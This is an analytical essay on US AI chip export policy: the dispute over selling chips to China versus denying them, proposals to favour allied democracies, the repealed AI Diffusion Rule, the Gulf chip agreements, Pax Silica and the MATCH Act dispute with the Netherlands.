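Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best-known advocate of selling AI chips to China. He argues that sales make China dependent on American technology, while bans force its companies to innovate and become more competitive (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Some members of the Trump administration agree. But Huang also told the Senate Banking Committee that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

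Amodei, Pottinger and Feith argue for denial, as do many members of both parties in Congress. At the same hearing, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting profit above national security.

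Both camps include companies with money at stake. Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that controls would slow.

The two camps also disagree about how soon AI will become decisive. If it does so by 2028, the chips that China will make in 2032 hardly matter, and denial looks better. If AI develops over decades, a strong Chinese chip industry could harm the United States more than a lead of some months would help it. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* also treats the dispute as one about timelines and predictions.

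Each theory makes predictions that evidence could contradict:

| Theory | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial keeps the lead | A wider compute gap brings a longer lag, fewer experiments and tighter limits on users | The lag shrinks for years while the compute gap widens, and copying can't explain it |
| Selling keeps China dependent | When sales resume, Chinese firms buy American chips and the push for domestic ones weakens | Beijing discourages purchases, or domestic chipmaking grows just as fast with sales as without |
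| Controls create a protected market | Chinese chip output and quality rise faster after controls tighten | Factories and tools, not orders, limit output |
| Scarcity breeds efficiency | Chinese models need less compute than equally good American ones of the same date | American models improve their efficiency as fast |
| Diminishing returns close the gap | Differences in useful work shrink even when the compute gap stays wide | Scores converge, but the leader's models keep doing much longer and harder tasks |

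China's response to US chip sales has already cast doubt on the dependence theory. When Washington allowed H20 and H200 sales, Beijing discouraged companies from using the chips on the mainland. In May 2026 Huang said that China's government had to decide how much of its market to protect and that he expected it to open over time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s CEO Sees China Opening Market to AI Chips From US* (2026). The same month he said that China had all the chips it needed and that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence", as Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* reports. If China has all the chips it needs, selling it more would create little dependence. Huang could reply that this is not a fair test of the theory, because three years of controls had already destroyed China's trust.

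Renting chips to China would fit the theory better than selling them, because a buyer keeps its chips if relations worsen, while an American cloud company can cut off a customer the same day. This would also give Beijing even more reason to avoid depending on rented chips.

The theory that denying compute slows a rival is harder to test than its supporters tend to admit. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the closeness of Chinese models to talent, loopholes and distillation. That may be right, but if supporters treat a long lag as evidence that the controls work and a short one as evidence of loopholes, no result could count against the controls. A fair test needs independent estimates of how many chips China has and how much its developers rely on distillation.

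## The arguments for favouring allied democracies

The choice between selling and denying chips mostly concerns China, but the US must also decide how to treat the rest of the world. Some proposals would give allied democracies better access to American chips and models than other countries get. The main ones come from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI and Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield.

### Amodei's entente

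Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Its members would secure their chip supply, develop AI quickly and delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and share its benefits (the carrot) with "a wider and wider group of countries" that supported the coalition's strategy to promote democracy (quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*). Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. He hoped the coalition's adversaries would become so isolated that they would do better to accept the same bargain.

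In January 2025, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) urged the incoming Trump administration in the Wall Street Journal to secure an advantage for the United States and "the free world". Later that month, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that equally capable AI would not necessarily make the United States and China equally powerful, because China could put more talent, money and attention into military uses and back them with its large industrial base.

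Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) argues for withholding chips, chipmaking tools and data centres from China. It is less specific about what allies would receive, apart from AI for their defence and intelligence services. It also proposes limits on how democracies use AI.

By September 2026, Amodei wanted democracies to share rules as well as technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposes that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they develop AI, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay also asks the US government to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad.

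Anthropic has a commercial interest in much of this. The Decoder notes Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which sells data software to governments. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was about to go public. But Anthropic also turns away Chinese-owned customers worldwide, which costs it revenue.

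### OpenAI's tiers

In March 2025, in response to a White House request for ideas, OpenAI proposed keeping the three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule but changing which countries belonged in each. Any country could join the top tier if it committed to "democratic AI principles", which meant using AI in ways that gave its citizens more freedom. Countries with a record of letting controlled chips leak to adversaries would face stricter security conditions in the middle tier. China and a few countries aligned with it would get no access. In the same submission, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri quotes this line as typical of how AI companies argue.

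OpenAI treated the tiers as markets as well as security categories. Two months later it launched OpenAI for Countries, which offered to help governments build data centres at home if they also invested in American ones. It defined AI as democratic if people could choose how they used it, competition was free, and governments were prevented from using it to amass control. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, so in practice OpenAI applied "democratic" more to the product than to the buyer's government. OpenAI could reply that the Emirates would otherwise buy from China, but that reasoning would justify selling to nearly any country.

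### Belfield's partnership and chip agreement

Belfield, who does not sell AI products, gives the most detail. Under one of his proposals, the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies would jointly build computing clusters and train the largest models. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid different shares of the cost and received technology and aircraft accordingly. The clusters would be in the United States, under American security. Users in member countries would access the model over a network, or licensed organisations there would hold copies of the weights under supervision.

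If a pilot succeeded, chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. A company that wanted to work on the largest models would then have to join.

Belfield would link chip access to safety through a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would work as follows:

1. An international agency sets safeguards for training the largest models and monitors whether countries follow them.
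2. Members refuse to export large quantities of the newest chips to any country that the agency has not found compliant.
3. A country that later complies can buy again.

Chips suit this scheme because they go out of date quickly. A country can't stockpile enough to stay at the frontier, so it has to keep complying.

Members would first need to know where the chips are. Belfield suggests a registry that could begin with reports from six companies, followed by random audits and then security features in the chips. One feature checks a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a chip were diverted from Europe to China, 8,000 kilometres further away, its reply would take at least 80 milliseconds longer. That delay is much longer than the few microseconds Belfield expects, and so easier to detect.

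Belfield ranks the partnership against private and purely national projects on seven qualities. He puts it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, which he offers as a contribution to an open debate.

### Preventing repression and conquest

Supporters of a democratic bloc give several reasons for it, and these favour different sets of countries. Amodei puts most weight on the danger from authoritarian states. Dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI could instead run swarms of armed drones, read all of a country's communications and tailor propaganda to each citizen. A state with a monopoly on such AI could also overpower its neighbours.

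One objection is that nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. Amodei isn't sure they would, because powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. Another objection is that defences would improve along with the weapons. He replies that only a country with comparable AI could build those defences.

This reasoning supports keeping chips from China much better than it supports any ranking of other countries. It is also a stronger argument about conquest than about repression, which may need few chips. If each of China's 1.4 billion people said or wrote 20,000 tokens a day, a model with 10 billion weights would need about 5.6 × 10^23 operations a day to read them all, at two operations per weight per token. An H100 running at 40% of its 8-bit speed does about 6.8 × 10^19 operations a day, so the job would take around 8,000 chips, plus those needed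 to turn speech into text. Tencent alone had reportedly received about 10,000 H200s by August 2026. Amodei himself thinks that an AI-enabled police state may be the default outcome within China.

### More chips, money and talent

Belfield expects that by 2030 a developer could train a model using 10^29 operations, which would take about 16 million H100s six months. The chips, buildings and power supply would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and allies could share the debt. So far American companies have raised the money themselves. But Woodward and Rogoyski consider most leading developers' debts higher, relative to their income, than nearly any other industry would tolerate, so there could again be a case for sharing costs.

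Allies have less to offer in computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the capacity for developing and running frontier models. But allies have ASML's lithography machines, TSMC's factories, South Korea's memory, skilled researchers in Britain and Canada, and cheap electricity in Scandinavia. If Washington shut them out, they could in theory pool these in a project of their own. Belfield calls that a distant second best, partly because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence.

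None of this depends on whether a country is a democracy. The Netherlands matters because ASML is based there, and a coalition that wanted money and energy would also invite the Gulf monarchies.

Trust is a better reason to prefer established allies. Members of a joint project would see valuable secrets, and the United States has shared intelligence with Britain, Canada and Australia for decades. But Klaus Fuchs, one of the most damaging spies in the wartime atomic bomb project, was a British citizen.

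### Customers and standards

Sales to allies pay for the next generation of chips and models, and countries that use American systems may adopt American rules for them. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the countries that lead in AI can shape the norms that govern it.

Amodei ridicules a similar argument for selling to China, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. He can still accept the argument for allies, since he objects to what the buyer would do with the product. But a dollar from the United Arab Emirates pays for as much research as a dollar from a democracy such as Denmark, so the need for revenue gives no reason to prefer democracies. While chips are scarce, selling them to allies also leaves fewer for buyers in the US.

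The argument about standards applies more specifically to democracies, because a government is more likely to share rules on privacy or surveillance with governments that face similar courts and voters. But those governments also set their own rules. The European Union passed its AI Act without waiting for the United States, and buying American chips doesn't oblige it to adopt American policy.

### Time for safety work

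In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei again argues for using part of the lead to work on safety. He calls the extra time a "buffer", but somebody has to make companies use it for safety.

American developers also race each other, and one that slows down alone loses customers. Abiri adds that politicians and companies cite the race with China as a reason to remove safety rules, so arguing for a lead can reduce the caution that the lead was supposed to allow. Amodei partly accepts the problem when he calls for common limits on speed. He notes that legal obstacles mean companies need government support for some of these limits.

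Belfield would instead bring most of the largest training runs into one project. This would remove much of the race among American companies, but also concentrate power by reducing perhaps four leading projects to one. He acknowledges that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

Allies add little to this argument directly. Nearly all the leading developers outside China are American, so the US government could slow them on its own. Allied rules would matter mainly if developers tried to avoid US rules by moving abroad.

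In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that the whole strategy is against American security interests. Tegmark thinks developers are closer to building AI that exceeds human abilities than to knowing how to control it, so whoever wins the race will be unable to control the AI they built. Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, which funded Belfield's paper. Amodei replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. If Tegmark is right about control, a larger lead helps only if democracies use all of it to stop development and solve the control problem.

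### Access as a reward

A supplier can influence what buyers do by setting conditions on access. Belfield would reward any country that follows safety rules, so democracies and autocracies alike would have to admit inspectors to qualify.

Amodei's original offer is more demanding, because a monarchy would have to support a strategy for spreading democracy and so perhaps help to end its own rule. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he also raises the possibility that autocracy will be unacceptable once powerful AI exists. A ruler who reads that has little reason to trust the offer, so it would work best on countries that are already democratic or moving that way.

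A reward for good conduct also has to be reliable. The June 2026 order that cut off access to Anthropic's newest models treated allies and adversaries alike. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access is a privilege that the supplying state can withdraw in days, and they advise other countries to negotiate guarantees. A guarantee would make good conduct more worthwhile, but it would limit Washington's freedom to act in an emergency.

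### Who counts as a democracy?

Neither Amodei nor Belfield says how to decide which countries qualify. Belfield's list of partners includes Britain, EU members of NATO, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. It leaves out India, the world's most populous country with competitive elections, so being an American ally seems to matter at least as much as being a democracy.

A country's politics can also change faster than a supplier can react. In December 2024 the president of South Korea, which makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, declared martial law. Parliament overturned the decree within hours, and the president later lost office. If the decree had held, South Korea might have left the bloc of allied democracies, and its partners would have had to choose between favouring only democracies and keeping their memory supply. They could not have recalled chips already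 in Korean data centres.

An independent democracy index would be more neutral than a US government decision, but such indexes usually appear once a year and governments dispute their scores. Withholding new chips while leaving old ones in place would at least put gradual pressure on a country whose institutions were weakening. Nobody has proposed a convincing way to apply the rule to the United States. Amodei concedes that the safeguards against governments using their security forces against their own people are already eroding in some democracies.

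### The race and a deal with Beijing

A bloc of allied democracies could make China race harder. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in the magazine Current Affairs, criticises Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and lead to an arms race. An entente that openly aims for military superiority is an obvious example. China's commerce ministry responded to Amodei's September essay within two days and, as Stan reports, dismissed it as Cold War thinking.

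Belfield thinks an allied project would frighten China less than a purely American one. A president planning a surprise attack would have to tell allies and companies about it. The partners would also produce risk assessments and test results for each other, and could show China edited versions. This comparison seems right, but China would still face a coalition built to stay ahead of it.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that Washington threaten to throttle trade to reach a deal that binds both sides. For such a threat to work, the United States must be willing to ease the pressure in return. Amodei instead wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which rules out one of the concessions Beijing would most want from a deal.

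The two governments can still cooperate on narrower matters where both gain and neither gives up an advantage. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House arranged with China in September 2026 while the chip controls remained in force. A joint slowdown would be much harder to agree on. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), in December he opposed any American pause that China did not join, and called the chance of China joining "very low", but added "we should try".

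### Countries outside the bloc

Belfield's suggested members have about 1.1 billion people if one counts the whole European Union. That is about 14% of the world's population.

Other countries would not necessarily lose the use of AI. A hospital in Kenya can use an American model over the internet without owning a chip. But Kenya could not train a leading model or stop a foreign supplier from cutting it off. Woodward and Rogoyski think smaller countries can realistically run models on their own territory and govern their own data, but can't train models as advanced as the leaders' models. A rule that denied them even the chips for running models would take away that limited independence and make Chinese suppliers more attractive.

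Belfield sees a moral case for sharing the benefits, because everyone bears some of the risk. He also notes that international agreements often look more like deals, and leaves open what poorer countries could bargain with.

### Abuse by the leading state

Amodei worries most about China's Communist Party, then about democracies that are strong in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own, in that order. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

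The limits he proposes are mostly domestic. He argues that governments should never use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own people, and should be very cautious with autonomous weapons, because a handful of people could command an army of drones. He supports new civil liberties laws, perhaps a constitutional amendment, since recording every conversation in public may be legal in the United States. But the country most likely to lead in AI would have to pass these laws against its own government's interests, and its allies couldn't enforce them.

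Current Affairs argues that the plan is naive about who would hold the power. It objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies when, by its account, the American president had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another. Amodei would presumably answer that a Chinese lead would be worse. That may justify denying chips to China, but it doesn't show that allies should unconditionally help the United States build an overwhelming advantage.

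Allies in Belfield's partnership would have few such conditions. He expects Washington to make the decisions, while its partners could complain or withdraw. A partner that withdrew would leave the clusters behind in the United States. Britain and Canada similarly contributed scientists and research to the Manhattan Project, but the United States kept them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

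Belfield describes a technical safeguard. Engineers could build chips that start a large training run only after several parties have approved it with cryptographic keys. He offers this as a defence against diversion, but it could also give allies a veto over an American project, so Washington would be reluctant to accept it.

### Other ways to choose partners

The United States could use several other rules to decide who gets chips. The table shows roughly how they would treat four countries.

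| Rule | France | Indonesia | United Arab Emirates | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour allied democracies | Favoured | Unclear: a democracy but not a treaty ally | Not favoured | Excluded |
| Sell to everyone except adversaries | Open | Open | Open | Excluded |
| Choose by security record | Probably favoured | Doubtful: Washington sees a high risk of diversion | Depends on its safeguards | Excluded |
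| Global regime with inspections | Open if it complies | Open if it complies | Open if it complies | Open if it complies |

**Selling to everyone except adversaries** is the simplest option and brings in the most revenue, which is why it suits Nvidia. It also avoids offending friendly countries by judging their politics. The main drawback is that large data centres would be in countries whose governments could seize them. Amodei considers this a real danger but a much smaller one than China, because a country with rented or imported chips usually has no company that can build frontier models.

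**Choosing by security record** would reward a country for stopping smuggling and protecting model weights. Officials can check both, and a government can improve its record within a few years. Belfield cites a five-level RAND scale for how well a developer protects its weights. When he wrote in 2024, no company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The levels meant to stop foreign governments are higher still. This approach would protect American technology better than a test of democracy, since an elected government can be bad at catching smugglers. But a well-organised dictatorship could pass the security test and then use the chips for repression, so Washington would need separate rules on use.

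**A global regime that includes China** would address the objections about racing and exclusion most directly. If every country with frontier developers followed the same safeguards, none could gain by cutting corners. Belfield sees three obstacles: hostility between the US and China, China's anger about the existing chip controls, and American fear of espionage. He thinks an agency of American allies is more likely. His chip agreement would at least offer China a path to looser controls if it can prove that it complies.

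Verification is the hardest part, because each government would have to let the other check its largest data centres without exposing its secrets. Belfield suggests remote monitoring that reveals how a chip is used but not what it is computing. He also points to the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which relied on intrusive inspections even though the two governments did not trust each other.

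## How US policy has treated allies in practice

The United States has openly ranked friendly countries for AI chip exports only once, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, and it never enforced the ranking. Every country in the top tier was a democracy, but so were dozens of countries in lower tiers. Washington has since approved large chip sales to two Gulf monarchies and added licence requirements for Brazil and Indonesia, so a country's form of government has not reliably predicted what it may buy.

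### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule would have required a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any country, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed this requirement for 18 partners. Twelve were European: Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The others were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS kept the existing near-ban for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5, including China. All other countries faced restrictions between these two levels.

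The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that no restrictions applied to sales to the 18 top-tier countries, but the legal text contained a few. A buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the top tier, or rent such companies enough computing to train a model above the rule's threshold. The exemption also depended on the parent company's country, so the German subsidiary of a Polish company did not qualify.

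The 18 countries were not quite equal to the United States either. A cloud company from the top tier could apply for a status that let it build data centres nearly anywhere, but it could place no more than 25% of its AI computing outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies with this status also had to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States.

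Buyers in the middle tier had three main routes. They could make small purchases without a licence, apply for a licence under a national cap, or pass a security review and become a "validated" company with a much larger allowance. The next table converts the limits into chips, using a TPP of 15,832 for the H100 and about 56,000 for the B300.

| Limit in the middle tier | TPP (millions) | H100s | B300s |
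|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 480 |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 49,900 | 14,100 |
| National cap if the government gave security assurances | 1,580 | 99,800 | 28,200 |
| One validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 11,300 |
| One validated company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 | 319,900 | 90,400 |

The White House's round figures of 1,700, 50,000, 100,000 and 320,000 "advanced GPUs" therefore match the rule if counted in H100s. But its fact sheet applies the smallest limit to each order, whereas the rule applies it to each buyer's yearly total from all sellers. The rule is also unclear about the national cap. It defines the cap as the total installed over three years, but elsewhere BIS says it will count the chips licensed in each calendar year.

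The cap was looser than its headline number because purchases by validated companies did not count towards it, and several such companies could operate in the same country. But BIS gave each validated company, including any in Poland, an allowance meant to keep it about 12 months, or one generation of chips, behind the clusters BIS expected the most advanced models to need.

### Which democracies fell in the middle tier

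BIS said it chose the 18 because their governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the common security interests of the United States and its allies. Its criteria did not include elections or civil liberties.

Formal alliances don't explain the list either. It included Ireland, which is neutral, and Taiwan, which has had no defence treaty with the United States since 1980. It left out 19 of NATO's 32 members and 17 of the European Union's 27, including Poland, Portugal, Greece and the three Baltic states. Switzerland, India and Brazil were also in the middle tier, on the same terms as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

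The bottom tier was based on Group D:5, the US list of countries under arms embargoes, so it didn't follow regime type exactly. Iraq and Lebanon are on the list, though both hold contested elections.

A middle-tier government could double its national cap by agreeing to align its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones. The White House presented these agreements as a way to build an ecosystem of "shared values" about AI. But the assurances in the rule itself are about protecting chips, so a monarchy that stopped smuggling could have earned the larger cap as easily as a democracy.

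### Objections and repeal

European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected on the day of the announcement, arguing that the whole EU should be able to buy American AI chips without limits and that it posed no security risk to the United States. The tiers also divided the EU's single market, in which goods normally move from Germany to Poland without a customs check. A month later the Commission announced plans for several "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A gigafactory in Poland would have used at least twice the country's cap, unless its owner became a validated company.

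American companies objected because they expected to lose sales. Nvidia opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Microsoft warned that countries in the middle tier would worry about their supply of American chips and turn to China. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, allies and industry feared that the rule would weaken competitiveness and hold back innovation.

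The warning about China was weak in the short run, since Huawei could not make enough chips even for Chinese customers, but it was stronger in the longer term. A government planning a data centre for 2028 can't be sure its supplier will still be allowed to sell to it, and a published cap gives it a reason to look for a second supplier.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Nextgov reports that BIS promised to issue a replacement in the future.

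The replacement never came in that form. For 18 months the rule stayed in the regulations while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) declined to enforce it, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure whether the parts that restated older guidance still applied. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. BIS kept two parts of it, an exception for private companies that handle AI chips to develop, manufacture or store them, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

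### The agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

BIS dropped the rule while President Trump was visiting Saudi Arabia at the start of a Gulf tour. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both had the energy, land and money for large data centres, and under the rule they would have faced the same cap as Poland.

In Abu Dhabi, Trump and the Emirati president announced a five-gigawatt campus of data centres, which the Emirati company G42 would build and American cloud companies would mostly use. Its first large part, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and Oracle. The preliminary agreement would reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. In return, the UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones and to invest at least as much in American data centres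 as in its own.

Saudi Arabia set up a state-backed AI company, Humain, in the same week. Nvidia said it would supply Humain with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000. The Saudi government also promised to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States.

Approvals came slowly and for much smaller numbers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. A GB300 uses the same processor as the B300, so each authorisation comes to

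35,000 × 56,000 = 1.96 billion TPP

or about two and a half times the national cap in the abandoned rule. But it is almost the same as the 1.9 billion that the rule would have allowed one validated company to have in one country by early 2026. If G42 had passed the security review, it could have bought nearly as many chips under the Biden administration's policy. The preliminary agreement goes much further. G42's share alone, 100,000 chips a year, would be 5.6 billion TPP, more than the rule would have let a validated company accumulate by 2027.

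These numbers are upper limits on sales, and fewer chips may have arrived. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the Emirates under licences from the Biden administration. Measured by TPP, that is about 6,800 H100s. It also had new licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s. It is uncertain how many of the chips approved for G42 and Humain were running by late 2026.

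Supporters of the agreements can point out that American companies would operate most of the computing in Abu Dhabi, which gives Washington more control than a sale to G42 would. G42 had also removed Huawei's equipment before Microsoft invested in it in 2024. Still, neither country chooses its rulers in elections, and neither had to promise political reform. Both gained access through investment and security commitments that few democracies could match, since an elected government can't easily commit hundreds of billions of dollars to another country's data centres.

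### The AI exports programme and Pax Silica

Two further initiatives show how the Trump administration chooses partners outside bilateral negotiations. Neither includes a chip quota.

President Trump created the American AI exports programme by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The government selects packages and can support them with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The programme has no member countries and does not require buyers to be democracies. Its stated purpose is to reduce the world's dependence on AI from America's adversaries, so a country that might otherwise buy from Huawei is an especially attractive customer. Companies must still obtain any export licences they need.

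Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a group of countries that cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chipmaking and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and India followed in February. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) describes a further round of initiatives that the State Department announced in June.

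In November 2026 the United States, India and eight other members signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) explains that the declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Members gain a place in the discussions, and perhaps goodwill when they apply for licences, but no legal right to chips.

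Most members are democracies, but Qatar and the Emirates are hereditary monarchies. All the members have something the supply chain needs, such as Japan's chipmaking tools, Australia's minerals or the Gulf's capital.

### Licences for Brazil and Indonesia

BIS released its rule on rented chips at almost the same time as the San Francisco Declaration. Local buyers in five countries now need licences for advanced chips. The five include Brazil and Indonesia, two of the world's largest democracies, and Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica.

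| Country | National government | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Local buyers since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Elected | Almost unrestricted | No general licence requirement |
| Poland | Elected | Capped | No general licence requirement |
| Brazil | Elected | Capped | Licence required |
| Indonesia | Elected | Capped | Licence required |
| United Arab Emirates | Hereditary | Capped | Licence required; large approvals under an agreement |
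| China | One-party | Barred | Licence required; denial likely except for chips such as the H200 |

The official reason, a risk of diversion, is easy to understand for Malaysia and Singapore, which have many data centres with Chinese tenants. It is less clear for Brazil from the public record, and the summary of the rule doesn't give reasons for individual countries.

The new requirement is stricter for a small buyer in Indonesia than the Diffusion Rule, which would have let it buy the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. It could be more generous to a large buyer, since there is no national cap. The list can also grow quickly, because the commerce secretary can add a country after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS warns that it may downgrade the export-control status of countries that tolerate evasion.

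Diversion risk is a defensible test, because a smuggled chip is equally useful in China regardless of who governs the country it came through. But a government that wanted to favour democracies could have helped Brazil and Indonesia improve their customs checks before restricting their companies.

### Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking tools

Washington also needs its allies' help to enforce its policy. The lithography machines that Chinese factories need come mainly from ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon in Japan. If the United States alone restricted its tools, Chinese factories would buy whatever they could from its allies, and American companies would lose sales for little benefit.

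The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. After negotiations with Washington in early 2023, it began requiring licences that September for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, the best of the older deep-ultraviolet type. A year later it extended the requirement to two older immersion models, which the United States had already restricted under its own law. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list in July 2023, covering cleaning, etching and deposition as well as lithography. The Japanese rules don't name China, but they require individual licences for exports there and exempt most shipments to a list of friendly countries.

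In exchange, Washington has mostly left these governments to regulate their own companies' exports. When BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. It did not exempt South Korea and Taiwan, although the Diffusion Rule would soon list both among 18 close partners.

The allied controls have had three large gaps:

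- **Timing.** Companies knew about the rules months in advance, and Chinese factories stocked up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, and it was higher still in 2024.
- **Scope.** The Dutch and Japanese rules restrict particular machines, while the American ones also restrict what particular factories may receive. A Chinese company can buy a less advanced machine for ordinary chips and use it for some of the steps in making advanced ones.
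- **Servicing.** Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. The United States has barred its citizens from supporting advanced Chinese factories since 2022, but engineers of other nationalities could continue to service many machines already in China.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, one of the three export-control bills in the annual defence bill, aims to close these gaps. It would cover immersion lithography machines and support for equipment already delivered to China, and would give allies 150 days to align their controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). Washington's leverage comes from the foreign direct product rule and from American parts, such as the light sources for ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines, which ASML makes in San Diego.

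The cost of the MATCH Act would fall mainly on the Netherlands. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, roughly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that the Dutch government has called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. The government objects on grounds of sovereignty as well as money, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). By late November the cabinet was also lobbying against the bill in Brussels, according to DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*.

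The bill's supporters reasonably argue that the existing gaps weaken everyone's controls. China can't quickly replace a machine that stops working for lack of spare parts, and voluntary alignment had left servicing largely open for four years. But the Dutch government also has a reasonable objection, since it had repeatedly tightened its rules at Washington's request and would now get a deadline instead of a negotiation. In those same weeks Nvidia held licences to sell H200s to China, so the United States was asking a Dutch company to give up sales there while approving sales by an American one.

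Congress seemed likely to pass the bill anyway. Tim Scott first backed these measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that negotiators released the final text late on 8 December with the MATCH Act still in it, and that both chambers had yet to vote.

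### Depending on access that Washington can revoke

Unlike the Diffusion Rule and the MATCH Act, the June 2026 order that cut off Anthropic's newest models gave allies no time to object. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in Britain, see this as a danger for "dependent states", their term for every country except the producer states, which in practice are the United States and China.

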